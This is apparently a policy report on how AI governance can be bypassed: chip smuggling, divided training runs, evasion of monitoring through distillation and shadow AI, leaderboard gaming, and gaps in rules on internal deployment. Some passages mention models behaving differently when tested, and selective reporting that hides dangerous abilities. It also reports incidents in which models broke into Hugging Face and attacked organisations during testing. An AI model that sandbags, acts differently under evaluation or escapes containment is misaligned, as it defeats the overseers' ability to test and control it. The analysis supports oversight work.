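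In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had no direct count and had to infer unreported smuggling from reported deals and other indirect evidence.

Court records suggest how much the estimate depends on finding the largest schemes. CyberScoop reports that Hsu and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 5 percent of the middle estimate for 2024. If the servers in the Super Micro case cost $40,000 for each chip inside them, the $2.5 billion of orders would cover about 62,000 chips, nearly half of the middle estimate. However, those orders were spread over two years, and prosecutors have not said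 that all of the servers reached China.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls that April. Prosecutors later alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted $510 million worth of servers during a few weeks of that period. If the allegation is true, either a small number of schemes handled much of the trade or the newspaper's minimum was well below the true total.

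Measuring the leakage from export controls requires knowing both how many chips were smuggled and how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. A smuggled chip may also be worth less to its owner than a legal one, because the owner can't ask the manufacturer for repairs and may struggle to buy matching equipment later.

### Renting chips in other countries

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia instead of smuggling them into China. The chips stay with the buyer named in the export papers, and only instructions and data cross the border. Chinese companies have trained AI models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026). For years American export controls applied mainly to the sale and movement of chips, so much of this rental was lawful.

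Renting chips is usually easier than buying smuggled ones. The customer gets working chips, electricity and technical support, with much less risk of prison or of paying for chips that customs officers then seize. A crackdown on smuggling alone would push some customers towards rental. Customers who can no longer rent because of restrictions will pay more for smuggled chips.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether an overseas data centre is serving foreign customers lawfully or hiding the diversion of chips. American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia chips, and House Democrats have asked for the records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). A customer's links to China are a reason to find out who owns the data centre, who pays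 it and who uses its chips, though they don't prove smuggling.

A CBS News investigation found that several Chinese-owned companies had bought advanced Nvidia chips inside the United States and that some later leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A sale between companies within the United States is not ordinarily an export, so it creates no export record. If the buyer later ships the chips abroad, the export rules apply, but by then the manufacturer may no longer know where they are.

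### What the November rule closes

The American licensing rule of November 2026 covers both rental, through overseas data centres with Chinese customers, and resale, through shipments to five countries where chips are often diverted. In the Los Angeles case that EconoTimes describes, shipments labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, two of the five, looked legitimate because exports there needed no licence at the time. An exporter using the same label now would have to apply for one first.

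The rental restriction covers any customer, anywhere in the world, whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the restriction by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore unless it conceals the connection.

The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States is a weaker point. The front company in the Tampa case and the warehouses in Houston were American. Exporters have to report transactions under the exemption, which at least gives officials a list of buyers to examine. They could look for companies that order far more chips than their business seems to need, as Ecuador's tax authority looked for firms with large sales and almost no declared income.

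### Chips from Chinese designers

Chinese companies can also use chips from domestic designers such as Huawei. This is lawful in China, and American officials have no sales records or location signals for chips that never pass through an American company. Officials can then control only how the chips are made, which is possible because the best factories and much of their equipment are outside China.

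That control also depends on knowing the customer, because a factory can inspect a design in detail and still not know who will receive the finished chip. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned out to match one in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

Factories already have to presume that certain advanced chips are subject to export controls. The November rule makes it harder for factories and packaging companies to overcome that presumption when the designer lacks American approval. This puts the burden of proof on the customer before production, and refusing an order is much easier than finding the chips later. The rule won't affect chips that Chinese factories make for Chinese designers. If those chips improve, American restrictions will matter less even without smuggling.

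### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Some researchers propose building limits into the chip so that it resists forbidden uses wherever it ends up. Nvidia tried a simpler version in 2021. People could mine the cryptocurrency ether, meaning earn it by running calculations on graphics cards. When ether's price soared, miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. In February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a card with a limiter that detected ether mining and roughly halved its speed. It also announced separate cards for miners to buy instead.

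The first limiter worked for less than three weeks. Nvidia put a revised limiter in cards it sold from May 2021. Miners recovered part of the lost speed within months and all of it by May 2022. Ethereum, the network that uses ether, ended mining that September, so the second limiter slowed miners at least partly for most of the time it was needed.

Miners had a strong shared interest in defeating the limiter. If a card earned $6 a day at full speed and $3 with the limiter, an owner of 1,000 cards would lose $3,000 a day, or more than $1 million a year. A method that worked for one miner would also work for many others. A company that trains AI models might gain even more from removing a limit, and a government could assign its own engineers to the task.

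AI training is also harder to recognise than ether mining, which repeats nearly the same calculation all day. A limiter could penalise honest customers by mistaking scientific computing for forbidden training, or miss some training runs if it were too cautious. But large AI systems sit in a modest number of data centres, where inspectors could check for tampering, while Nvidia had no practical way to inspect cards in millions of homes.

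The revised mining limiter went into new cards, so it did not affect the older ones miners already owned. Data centres keep AI chips for years, so a limit that failed after twelve months would leave many unrestricted chips in use. The manufacturer could repair the limit remotely only if it kept some access to the chips it had sold, and China's government has already objected to the possibility of such access.

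## Can large-scale AI training stay below the reporting threshold?

Even without hiding where its chips are, as smugglers do, a developer could hide the size of a training run by splitting it into pieces that each look too small to report. Bank customers have long split cash transactions in the same way to avoid reporting, and American law has had decades to adapt.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

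FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, explains that the $10,000 reporting threshold covers cash withdrawals as well as deposits, and applies to each business day's total across all of a bank's branches. If someone deposits $6,000 in cash at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank has to report $11,000, provided it knows both deposits are for the same person.

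Customers could still spread their deposits over several days or banks. Drug traffickers did so in the 1980s, and some federal appeals courts held that this was not a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress made the practice a crime in October 1986. The offence covers cash transactions of any amount, at any number of banks and over any number of days, if the purpose is to avoid a report. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum of five years in prison, or ten if the customer also breaks another federal law or is involved in a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year.

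A law that depends on the customer's purpose covers new ways of splitting money, unlike the EU's cap on dark trading, which covered only particular waivers. But prosecutors have to prove that purpose, and in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that they also had to prove the customer knew structuring was illegal. The Justice Department had to drop many cases, and people already convicted filed many petitions with the courts. Congress removed the requirement that September.

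Banks look for structuring in the pattern of a customer's transactions. FFIEC's *Appendix G* warns that deposits of $9,900 on Monday and again on Wednesday don't prove structuring, since a busy shop might take in that much. The bank should check the account's history and what it knows about the customer. Stronger signs include a stack of consecutively numbered money orders in the same handwriting. A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report, and structuring is one of the crimes banks report most often.

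Companies with the same owner are a harder problem. Banks presume that such companies are independent and add their cash together only if there is evidence that they aren't, for example if they share staff and an address or pay each other's bills.

The Treasury can also order businesses in a particular area to report smaller sums. *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026) describes an order requiring certain money-transfer and similar businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

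### Dividing a training run

An AI developer could train a model in stages, using a different account or cloud company for each stage. It could also train at several sites at once and combine the results, or disguise the training as another kind of computing.

Dividing a training run would make it harder for others to notice, but it would not change the developer's legal duties, because the European and Californian thresholds apply to all the compute used to train a model. Today developers report their own totals, so a dishonest developer could understate the figure without dividing the run. Dividing it becomes worthwhile only when someone else, such as a cloud company, is also measuring the compute.

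### What a cloud company could notice

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for cloud companies to detect divided runs without looking at customers' code or data. The companies would combine their existing records of chip rentals and internet traffic with measurements of energy use and of the data that flows between servers.

In this method, software first compares each job with limits on total compute, speed and the capacity of the connections between servers. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three limits, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. The software then adds up each customer's jobs in both categories. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within a few years, an inspector investigates further.

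The first step uses a much lower compute limit than the law does: Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for a legal threshold of 10²⁶. If a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ FLOP into 20 consecutive jobs of 5 × 10²⁴, each job is far below the legal threshold but above the lower limit, so the software adds them together and gets the full 10²⁶.

When a developer trains a model at several sites at once, the sites have to exchange updates to the model. Since training normally causes little outside traffic, this exchange would stand out. Researchers have cut the exchange about 500-fold, but the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used models with at most a billion parameters. They argue that even after a 1,000-fold cut, the largest runs would still produce heavy traffic at regular intervals.

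A customer can disguise a training job by adding fake activity, but can't remove the computing that training needs, so the job still exceeds this method's limit. A large weather simulation may exceed it too, but Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few customers can afford computing on this scale.

They conclude that detection is probably feasible and practical. This is a reasoned argument, however, and they did not try the method on real cloud records. It assumes that:

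- fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs
- these companies can record the necessary measurements
- they can establish who their customers are
- they share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator
- developers want to finish training within about 18 months, before rivals overtake them.

Information sharing is only partly in place, and extending it would require cooperation between rival governments. Identity checks are also a weak point, because the method adds up jobs by customer. Front companies have allegedly fooled sellers of AI chips, and a developer using two front companies would look like two customers. Cloud companies could look for shared staff, addresses and payments, as banks do.

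Seferis and Fist rely on low limits and inspections to deal with disguised jobs. Better detection software could reduce the number of inspections, and researchers have begun to test it against attempts to fool it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that uses basic chip readings, such as power use and temperature, to tell whether a chip is training a model. The software was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised jobs.

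Even a 43 percent detection rate could be useful against a run divided into many jobs. If the software had an independent 43 percent chance of catching each of ten jobs, it would miss all ten less than 1 percent of the time. But jobs from the same run would probably share a disguise, so software that missed one would tend to miss the others. The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud customer doesn't control the machines, but a company that owns its chips might falsify the readings unless the hardware prevents it.

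Seferis and Fist say their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a large model almost independently and combine them at the end, because the sites would exchange too little data for anyone to notice. Nobody had shown that this worked for the largest models, but Seferis and Fist want governments to follow the research closely. If it starts to work, regulators may need chips that let them verify what was computed.

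### Finding chips that nobody declared

A cloud company can only monitor chips in its own data centres. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), governments enforcing an international limit on AI training would have to stop monitored data centres from breaking the rules, make sure that new chips go to monitored data centres, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The paper examines how each task changes as the compute threshold falls.

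Inspectors at a monitored data centre know where every chip is and, as a last resort, can cut the power. Governments can follow new chips from the factory because so few factories make them, and could halt production if tracking failed. A lower threshold makes monitoring data centres and tracking new chips more expensive, but not impossible. To find undeclared chips, however, inspectors first have to know where to look, and a smaller site has fewer workers, leaves less paperwork and looks more like an ordinary building.

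Sales and company records are a good starting point for investigators. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, without naming a company, and the others to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place, running at 40 percent of full speed, could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days.

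Knowing who owns the chips is also not enough to locate them. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips, although it was never meant to include small sites.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling equipment that looks too large for its building, while smaller sites can use the same kind of equipment as hospitals and hotels. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis, whose software found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

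Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Between about 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Investigators looking for sites that small would have to check far more data centres, as well as factories and other businesses that use power around the clock.

How much this matters depends on the threshold. A site with 10,000 H100s, which is at the edge of what satellites can find, would take about ten months at 40 percent of full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations (the Californian threshold), one month to perform 10²⁵ and three days to perform 10²⁴. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would ban training above a set level of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

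All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an undetected site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which might stop enforcement before the technical ones do.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that the hardware needed to evade a threshold by spreading a training run over many small sites would cost about $1.6 million at 10²⁴ FLOP and $3.8 billion at 10²⁶. Many companies could afford $1.6 million, but the very few that could afford $3.8 billion would struggle to spend it on chips unnoticed.

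### Proposed remedies

One proposed agreement would make owners register any group of chips faster than 16 H100s. Rahman would add a memory limit, because the chips at a site must hold the model, or their part of it, in memory during training. Owners would then have to register any site that exceeded 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Rahman estimates that this would make a 10²⁵ FLOP run that evaded registration about 50 percent more expensive, and that training a model of the same quality would take about five times as many sites. More sites would mean more staff and suppliers who might report what they see. Ordinary research workstations would stay well below the limit.

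Governments could instead lower the limit on speed. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive, since officials would have to monitor many more small sites.

Rahman also recommends a register of chips with location checks. Spreading a run over many sites is inefficient, so an evader needs more chips in total and must hide more of them from the register. If many chips stopped responding at once, that would be a warning. The register would work less well for older chips whose location can't be verified. Inspections at short notice could also help, because evidence from one site may lead inspectors to the others.

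Monitoring internet traffic is more controversial. Rahman thinks it would achieve very little, while Seferis and Fist make traffic central to their method. They are largely describing different observers. A cloud company can connect traffic to a particular customer's large computing job, whereas an internet provider sees encrypted data from millions of customers and doesn't know which of them own AI chips.

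Officials could also collect information about customers below the threshold. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, proposes that American cloud companies regularly report how much compute they rent to each region of the world. This might reveal structuring early enough for officials to change the rules. Similarly, American banks must already identify individual customers who buy a money order with $3,000 or more in cash.

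Legislators could also copy the 1986 banking law and ban dividing a run to avoid a report. That would cover methods nobody has thought of yet. But developers also have honest reasons to use several data centres, such as too little electricity at any one of them, so the purpose could be hard to prove.

### Why thresholds weaken without cheating

Even if every developer reported honestly, a fixed compute threshold would gradually cover less of what legislators intended. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slowest of these rates, or in about seven months at the fastest. A developer could then train a model as capable as today's largest without reaching California's threshold.

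By contrast, inflation has made the $10,000 cash reporting threshold cover a growing number of ordinary transactions. The threshold dates from the early 1970s, when $10,000 bought more than seven times as much as it does now. The Treasury is considering higher thresholds that would also depend on how long a bank has known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

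Compute thresholds are harder to update because training runs are growing, which is a reason to raise the thresholds, while models trained below them are becoming more capable, which is a reason to lower them. If legislators raise a threshold to keep up with the largest runs, they exempt models that would recently have counted as the most advanced, but lowering it to account for better algorithms imposes duties on many more developers.

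Developers also improve models by using more compute after the initial training. A model may produce many answers and choose the best, or work through a problem at length before it replies. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the European threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model, and the revoked American one didn't either. He suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that does more work on each answer. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but they would put the second model below both the Californian and the European thresholds.

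*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that developers already use about four times as much compute to run models as to train them. The paper proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and the compute used to run the model. With equal weights, a tenfold increase in either would raise the score by the same amount.

A regulator would have trouble using such a measure. The total compute spent on running a model depends partly on how many customers it has, which doesn't affect how capable it is. Compute per answer would be a better guide, but it varies by task, and customers may increase it after the developer has reported a figure. One reason for optimism, according to Barnett, is that a model that needs a lot of computing to do something dangerous may only be able to do it in large data centres that governments already monitor.

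### Thresholds as a first filter

Some researchers see these problems as a reason to give up on compute thresholds. Ansari cites Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is too unstable to regulate by, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless.

Ansari considers thresholds useful for identifying models that may need attention, but inadequate as a complete regulatory system. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, whereas most tests of a model's abilities have to wait until the model exists. The estimate is also inexpensive, and nearly all developers can tell at once that they are far below the threshold, so regulators can concentrate on the few that are not.

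If passing the threshold only leads to closer examination, a large, harmless model goes through some unnecessary tests and the mistake is easily corrected. A small, dangerous model is a bigger problem because nobody examines it. Regulators would need another way to find such models, such as testing any model that performs unusually well for its size. They could also ask for basic information at a much lower threshold than the one for full legal duties. For instance, the agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP would monitor it from 10²² FLOP.

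Compute may not remain useful even as a filter. Barnett expects that governing AI through compute will eventually become infeasible if algorithms keep improving, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. He therefore argues that governments that want to keep the option of limiting AI would probably also have to restrict some research into more efficient training. That would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because inspectors would have to monitor what researchers work on, and AI systems may increasingly do the research.

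## How could the monitoring of AI models be bypassed?

Testing a model and logging its use show what it does more directly than measuring its training compute. Users may avoid this monitoring because they want privacy, a more convenient tool or an answer that one service refuses to give. Competitors may avoid it because they want to copy the model. The developer may avoid it to get a flattering test result, or to use a model long before a regulator hears of it.

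### Unapproved AI at work

Many employers approve certain AI tools and record how staff use them. An employee who finds those tools inconvenient can open a personal account on a phone, much as bankers moved to WhatsApp. Survey estimates of the share of employees who do something like this range from a fifth to three quarters, largely because the survey questions differ.

The lowest figure comes from a survey by the computer maker Lenovo, in which between a fifth and a third of employees used AI outside the control of their IT department, as Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in 12 countries in December 2025 and January 2026, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*.

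The careers site Resume Now got the highest figure, 76 percent, when it asked 1,020 employees in May 2026 about AI tools they had found for themselves. An employer might be happy with such a tool. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 41 percent of workers said their employer had given them no AI tools, training or guidance, so many of them may not have broken any rule.

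Three other surveys measured how many employees used tools their employer had not approved. BlackFog, a security company, found that 49 percent of 2,000 British and American employees did, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026). Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* reported 52 percent. Cybernews, a security news site, found 59 percent among 1,003 employed American adults in August 2025, according to MarketingProfs. BlackFog and Okta both sell security software, so alarming results help their marketing, but the three figures are fairly close.

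Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study which found that employees regularly used personal AI tools for work in over 90 percent of companies, while only 40 percent of companies had bought official subscriptions. The first figure is a share of companies, not of employees. The study drew on interviews with 52 organisations and survey responses from 153 senior leaders.

Managers often know about this use. In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent of those using unapproved tools said their direct manager knew and supported it, and 93 percent of executives and senior managers used such tools themselves, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2025). A likely reason, according to Journal of Accountancy, is that although about half of employees had approved tools, only 33 percent said those tools fully met their needs.

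The surveys don't measure how people use the tools or how often, so someone who once asked a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as someone who pastes in customer records every day. But three quarters of the unapproved users in the Cybernews survey admitted sharing possibly sensitive information, so the employer's loss of control matters even when the manager approves.

### Other services and open-weight models

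When an employee switches to a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI records their requests but their employer doesn't. Someone refused or banned by one developer can try another with different rules. They can also go through a reseller, which passes on requests from many customers under its own account. The developer still sees the requests but may not know who wrote them.

Open-weight models let users avoid monitoring more completely, because the developer can't log the requests, close the user's account or withdraw the model. But hardware limits who can run them. At one byte per parameter, the parameters of a 400-billion-parameter model alone would fill five H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most people who want a model that large will therefore use one hosted by a cloud company, which could keep records even though the developer can't. A model with 8 billion parameters fits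 on a good home computer, where nobody else sees the requests, but it can do much less.

### Copying a rival's model

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Many developers distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A company that distils a rival's model gains some of its abilities without the rival's monitoring. If the company publishes the result as an open-weight model, anyone can use those abilities without that monitoring.

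According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which one busy programmer could reach. The scale becomes obvious only when somebody connects the accounts, as with bank deposits split up to stay below a reporting threshold.

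That September, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a broader accusation in a joint advisory, which described copying on an "industrial scale" by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers, cloud providers and shared subscriptions, which hid who was querying the models.

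The agencies say this breached the American companies' terms of use and evaded their regional restrictions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of distillation to build competing models, but the technique is not itself illegal, as Reuters reported in November 2026. An American developer can close an account that breaks its terms, but this is a weak penalty for a company that has already collected the answers and can open another through a reseller.

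China rejected similar accusations earlier in the year. Its embassy in Washington called a White House memo from April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and said China respects intellectual property, according to TechRadar. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, a different argument from denying its use.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September, and DeepSeek had already released R1 in January. Either the period or the list must be wrong. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, since Anthropic and OpenAI had made their own accusations, but it is a reason not to rely on the account's details.

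A larger disagreement is about how much copying has helped. The agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that the copied abilities may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

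### Why most use may stay within view

Monitoring could still cover most AI use despite these ways around it, because the monitored services are usually better or easier to use. Even the companies accused of copying kept using American models, and the traces of their requests exposed them.

The workplace surveys fit this argument. BlackFog found that 58 percent of employees who used unapproved tools relied on free versions, and Lenovo describes employees outside their IT department's control as using consumer AI services. Those employees have mostly moved from tools their employer monitors to tools the developer monitors. That doesn't help an employer worried about leaks, but the developer can still look for dangerous requests.

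The people a government most wants to monitor have the strongest reason to switch to AI models that nobody monitors. Suppose 10 million people use AI and 1,000 of them want help with something dangerous. If half of those 1,000 switch, along with 5 percent of the other users, monitoring still covers about 95 percent of all users but misses 500 of the 1,000 who want dangerous help.

Even then, monitoring has some benefit if the people who leave have to use a weaker model. That benefit lasts only until an unmonitored model can do what they want. The surveys can't show how close that is, because they measure how employees get their AI tools, not what open-weight models can do.

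### Tuning for a public leaderboard

Developers can also influence what monitoring finds by preparing for a test they know in advance. One carmaker did this with a defeat device that detected when the car was being tested. An AI developer can get a better score without such a device, by training the model on similar questions or choosing which version to submit.

Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and asks which is better, then turns the votes into a score for each model. In April 2025 Meta promoted its new Llama 4 Maverick model with a high Arena score. The score belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it had released for download. Meta had labelled the tested version experimental, but the leaderboard's organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The released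 version later ranked far lower.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the leaderboard let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models, and identified 27 versions that Meta tested privately in the month before Llama 4 came out. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

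Choosing the best score creates a bias even when every version is equally good. Each score is partly luck, because it depends on which users vote and which opponents the model meets. If a developer submits N versions with scores s₁ to s_N, the expected value of the highest score is greater than the expected value of any one of them:

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s₁]

To show this, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If that margin covers 95 percent of cases, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points above the model's true level on average. Submitting versions that differ in quality gives a larger gain, but part of it is real because the developer has found a better model. Two different versions of another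 model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Training on the leaderboard's own data can also raise a model's score. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The researchers recommend publishing every score, including those from private versions, and limiting how many versions a developer can test at once.

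A misleading score on Chatbot Arena mostly harms customers and rival developers. A developer could use the same method to make a model look less dangerous, by testing several versions for dangerous abilities and reporting only the lowest score. A regulator would have to know about every test to notice. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

### Models that only their makers use

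A developer can use a model inside the company for months before releasing it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI also used several 2026 models before release. Companies have good reasons for this, including testing. But if a legal duty begins only at release, a developer can postpone it by keeping the model internal, even while the model does valuable work.

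Internal use can also carry more risk than public release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often give staff versions of models with fewer safeguards and let these models read private code, run programs on company servers or start new training runs. Internal use produces almost none of the complaints, news reports and outside research that can alert a regulator after a public release.

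Regulators may need to know a model's size and abilities to establish that a law applies, but may have no power to demand that information until they have established it. A federal bill that Kwon and Casper examined would let officials request a developer's code and model parameters. But its main penalty is a ban on releasing a model that breaks the rules, which doesn't affect a company that never planned to release it.

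California, New York and Illinois have written laws that directly cover internal use of AI models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. Its requirement to publish reports on new models applies only to releases, because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describe similar duties in the other two states.

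| State | Summary of internal-use risks | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, from January 2027 | Every three months | Developers must register |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Developers must register, whistleblowers have protection, and independent audits begin in 2028 |

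These summaries give the state the developer's conclusions but not the underlying test results. The public doesn't see the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have required public disclosure of internal risk assessments, but California's legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

All three laws also refer to using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York don't define the word, and that developers decide which changes to a model are large enough to report. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it a little every day and have a much more capable one by March without making any single change that it considers significant. Illinois's auditors could question that judgement, because they will check whether a developer follows its own safety framework,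 which has to cover internal use. The developer will choose and pay the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result.

It remains unclear how far the EU's AI Act covers internal use. The Act applies to a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and a general-purpose model inside such a system counts as being on the market. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and it excludes systems used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that using a model to speed up commercial development shouldn't qualify as scientific research. Pistillo considers the wider question of how far the Act covers internal use open.

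The European Commission may soon have to take a position on two incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. Officials could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers models still in testing. Since August, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their annual sales.

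## How can designers find the bypass routes before a rule takes effect?

Trading companies had substitutes ready before Europe's cap on dark trading began because they had studied the rule for ways around it. A regulator can look for these workarounds while the rule is still a draft. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has a formal method for this kind of search, called acquisition path analysis.

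### Listing the routes to a bomb

The IAEA's glossary defines an acquisition path as a sequence of steps by which a state could obtain enough material for a nuclear weapon, which for plutonium means about 8 kg. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes how the agency's staff find these paths. They collect what is known about the state's nuclear facilities and plans, draw every technically plausible path, assess whether the state could carry out each step, and estimate how long the whole path would take. According to Bytchkov and Cooley's *IAEA Safeguards System*, a path is plausible if the state could complete it within five years. The staff do not consider whether the state wants a weapon.

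The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) works through the example of a country that has declared a uranium processing plant and a small research reactor. The country could take uranium from the plant, prepare it at a secret site, irradiate it in the declared reactor and extract plutonium at another secret site. The agency sets an objective for each step, such as detecting missing uranium or misuse of the reactor, and then chooses checks for each objective. Accounts of nuclear material can reveal a loss at the plant, and inspectors can visit the reactor. For the secret sites, the agency has to rely more on other information, including published sources.

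The agency concentrates on steps that produce material close to weapons grade, steps it has a good chance of detecting, and steps that several paths share. If three paths need the same reactor, one good check there covers all three.

### Scoring the routes

Listner, Canty and colleagues propose a numerical version of the method in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*. Their version is separate from the IAEA's own guide. Experts grade each step from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The step's score is the average of the three grades, and a path's score is the sum of its steps' scores. Software then lists all the paths, starting with the lowest score.

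The easiest path may not be the most tempting, because inspectors may already be watching it. In the model, success by the easiest path is worth 1 to the state. Success by any other path is worth d, the lowest score divided by that path's score. If β is the chance that every check misses the path, and b is what the state loses if inspectors catch it, the path is worth on average

d · β − b · (1 − β)

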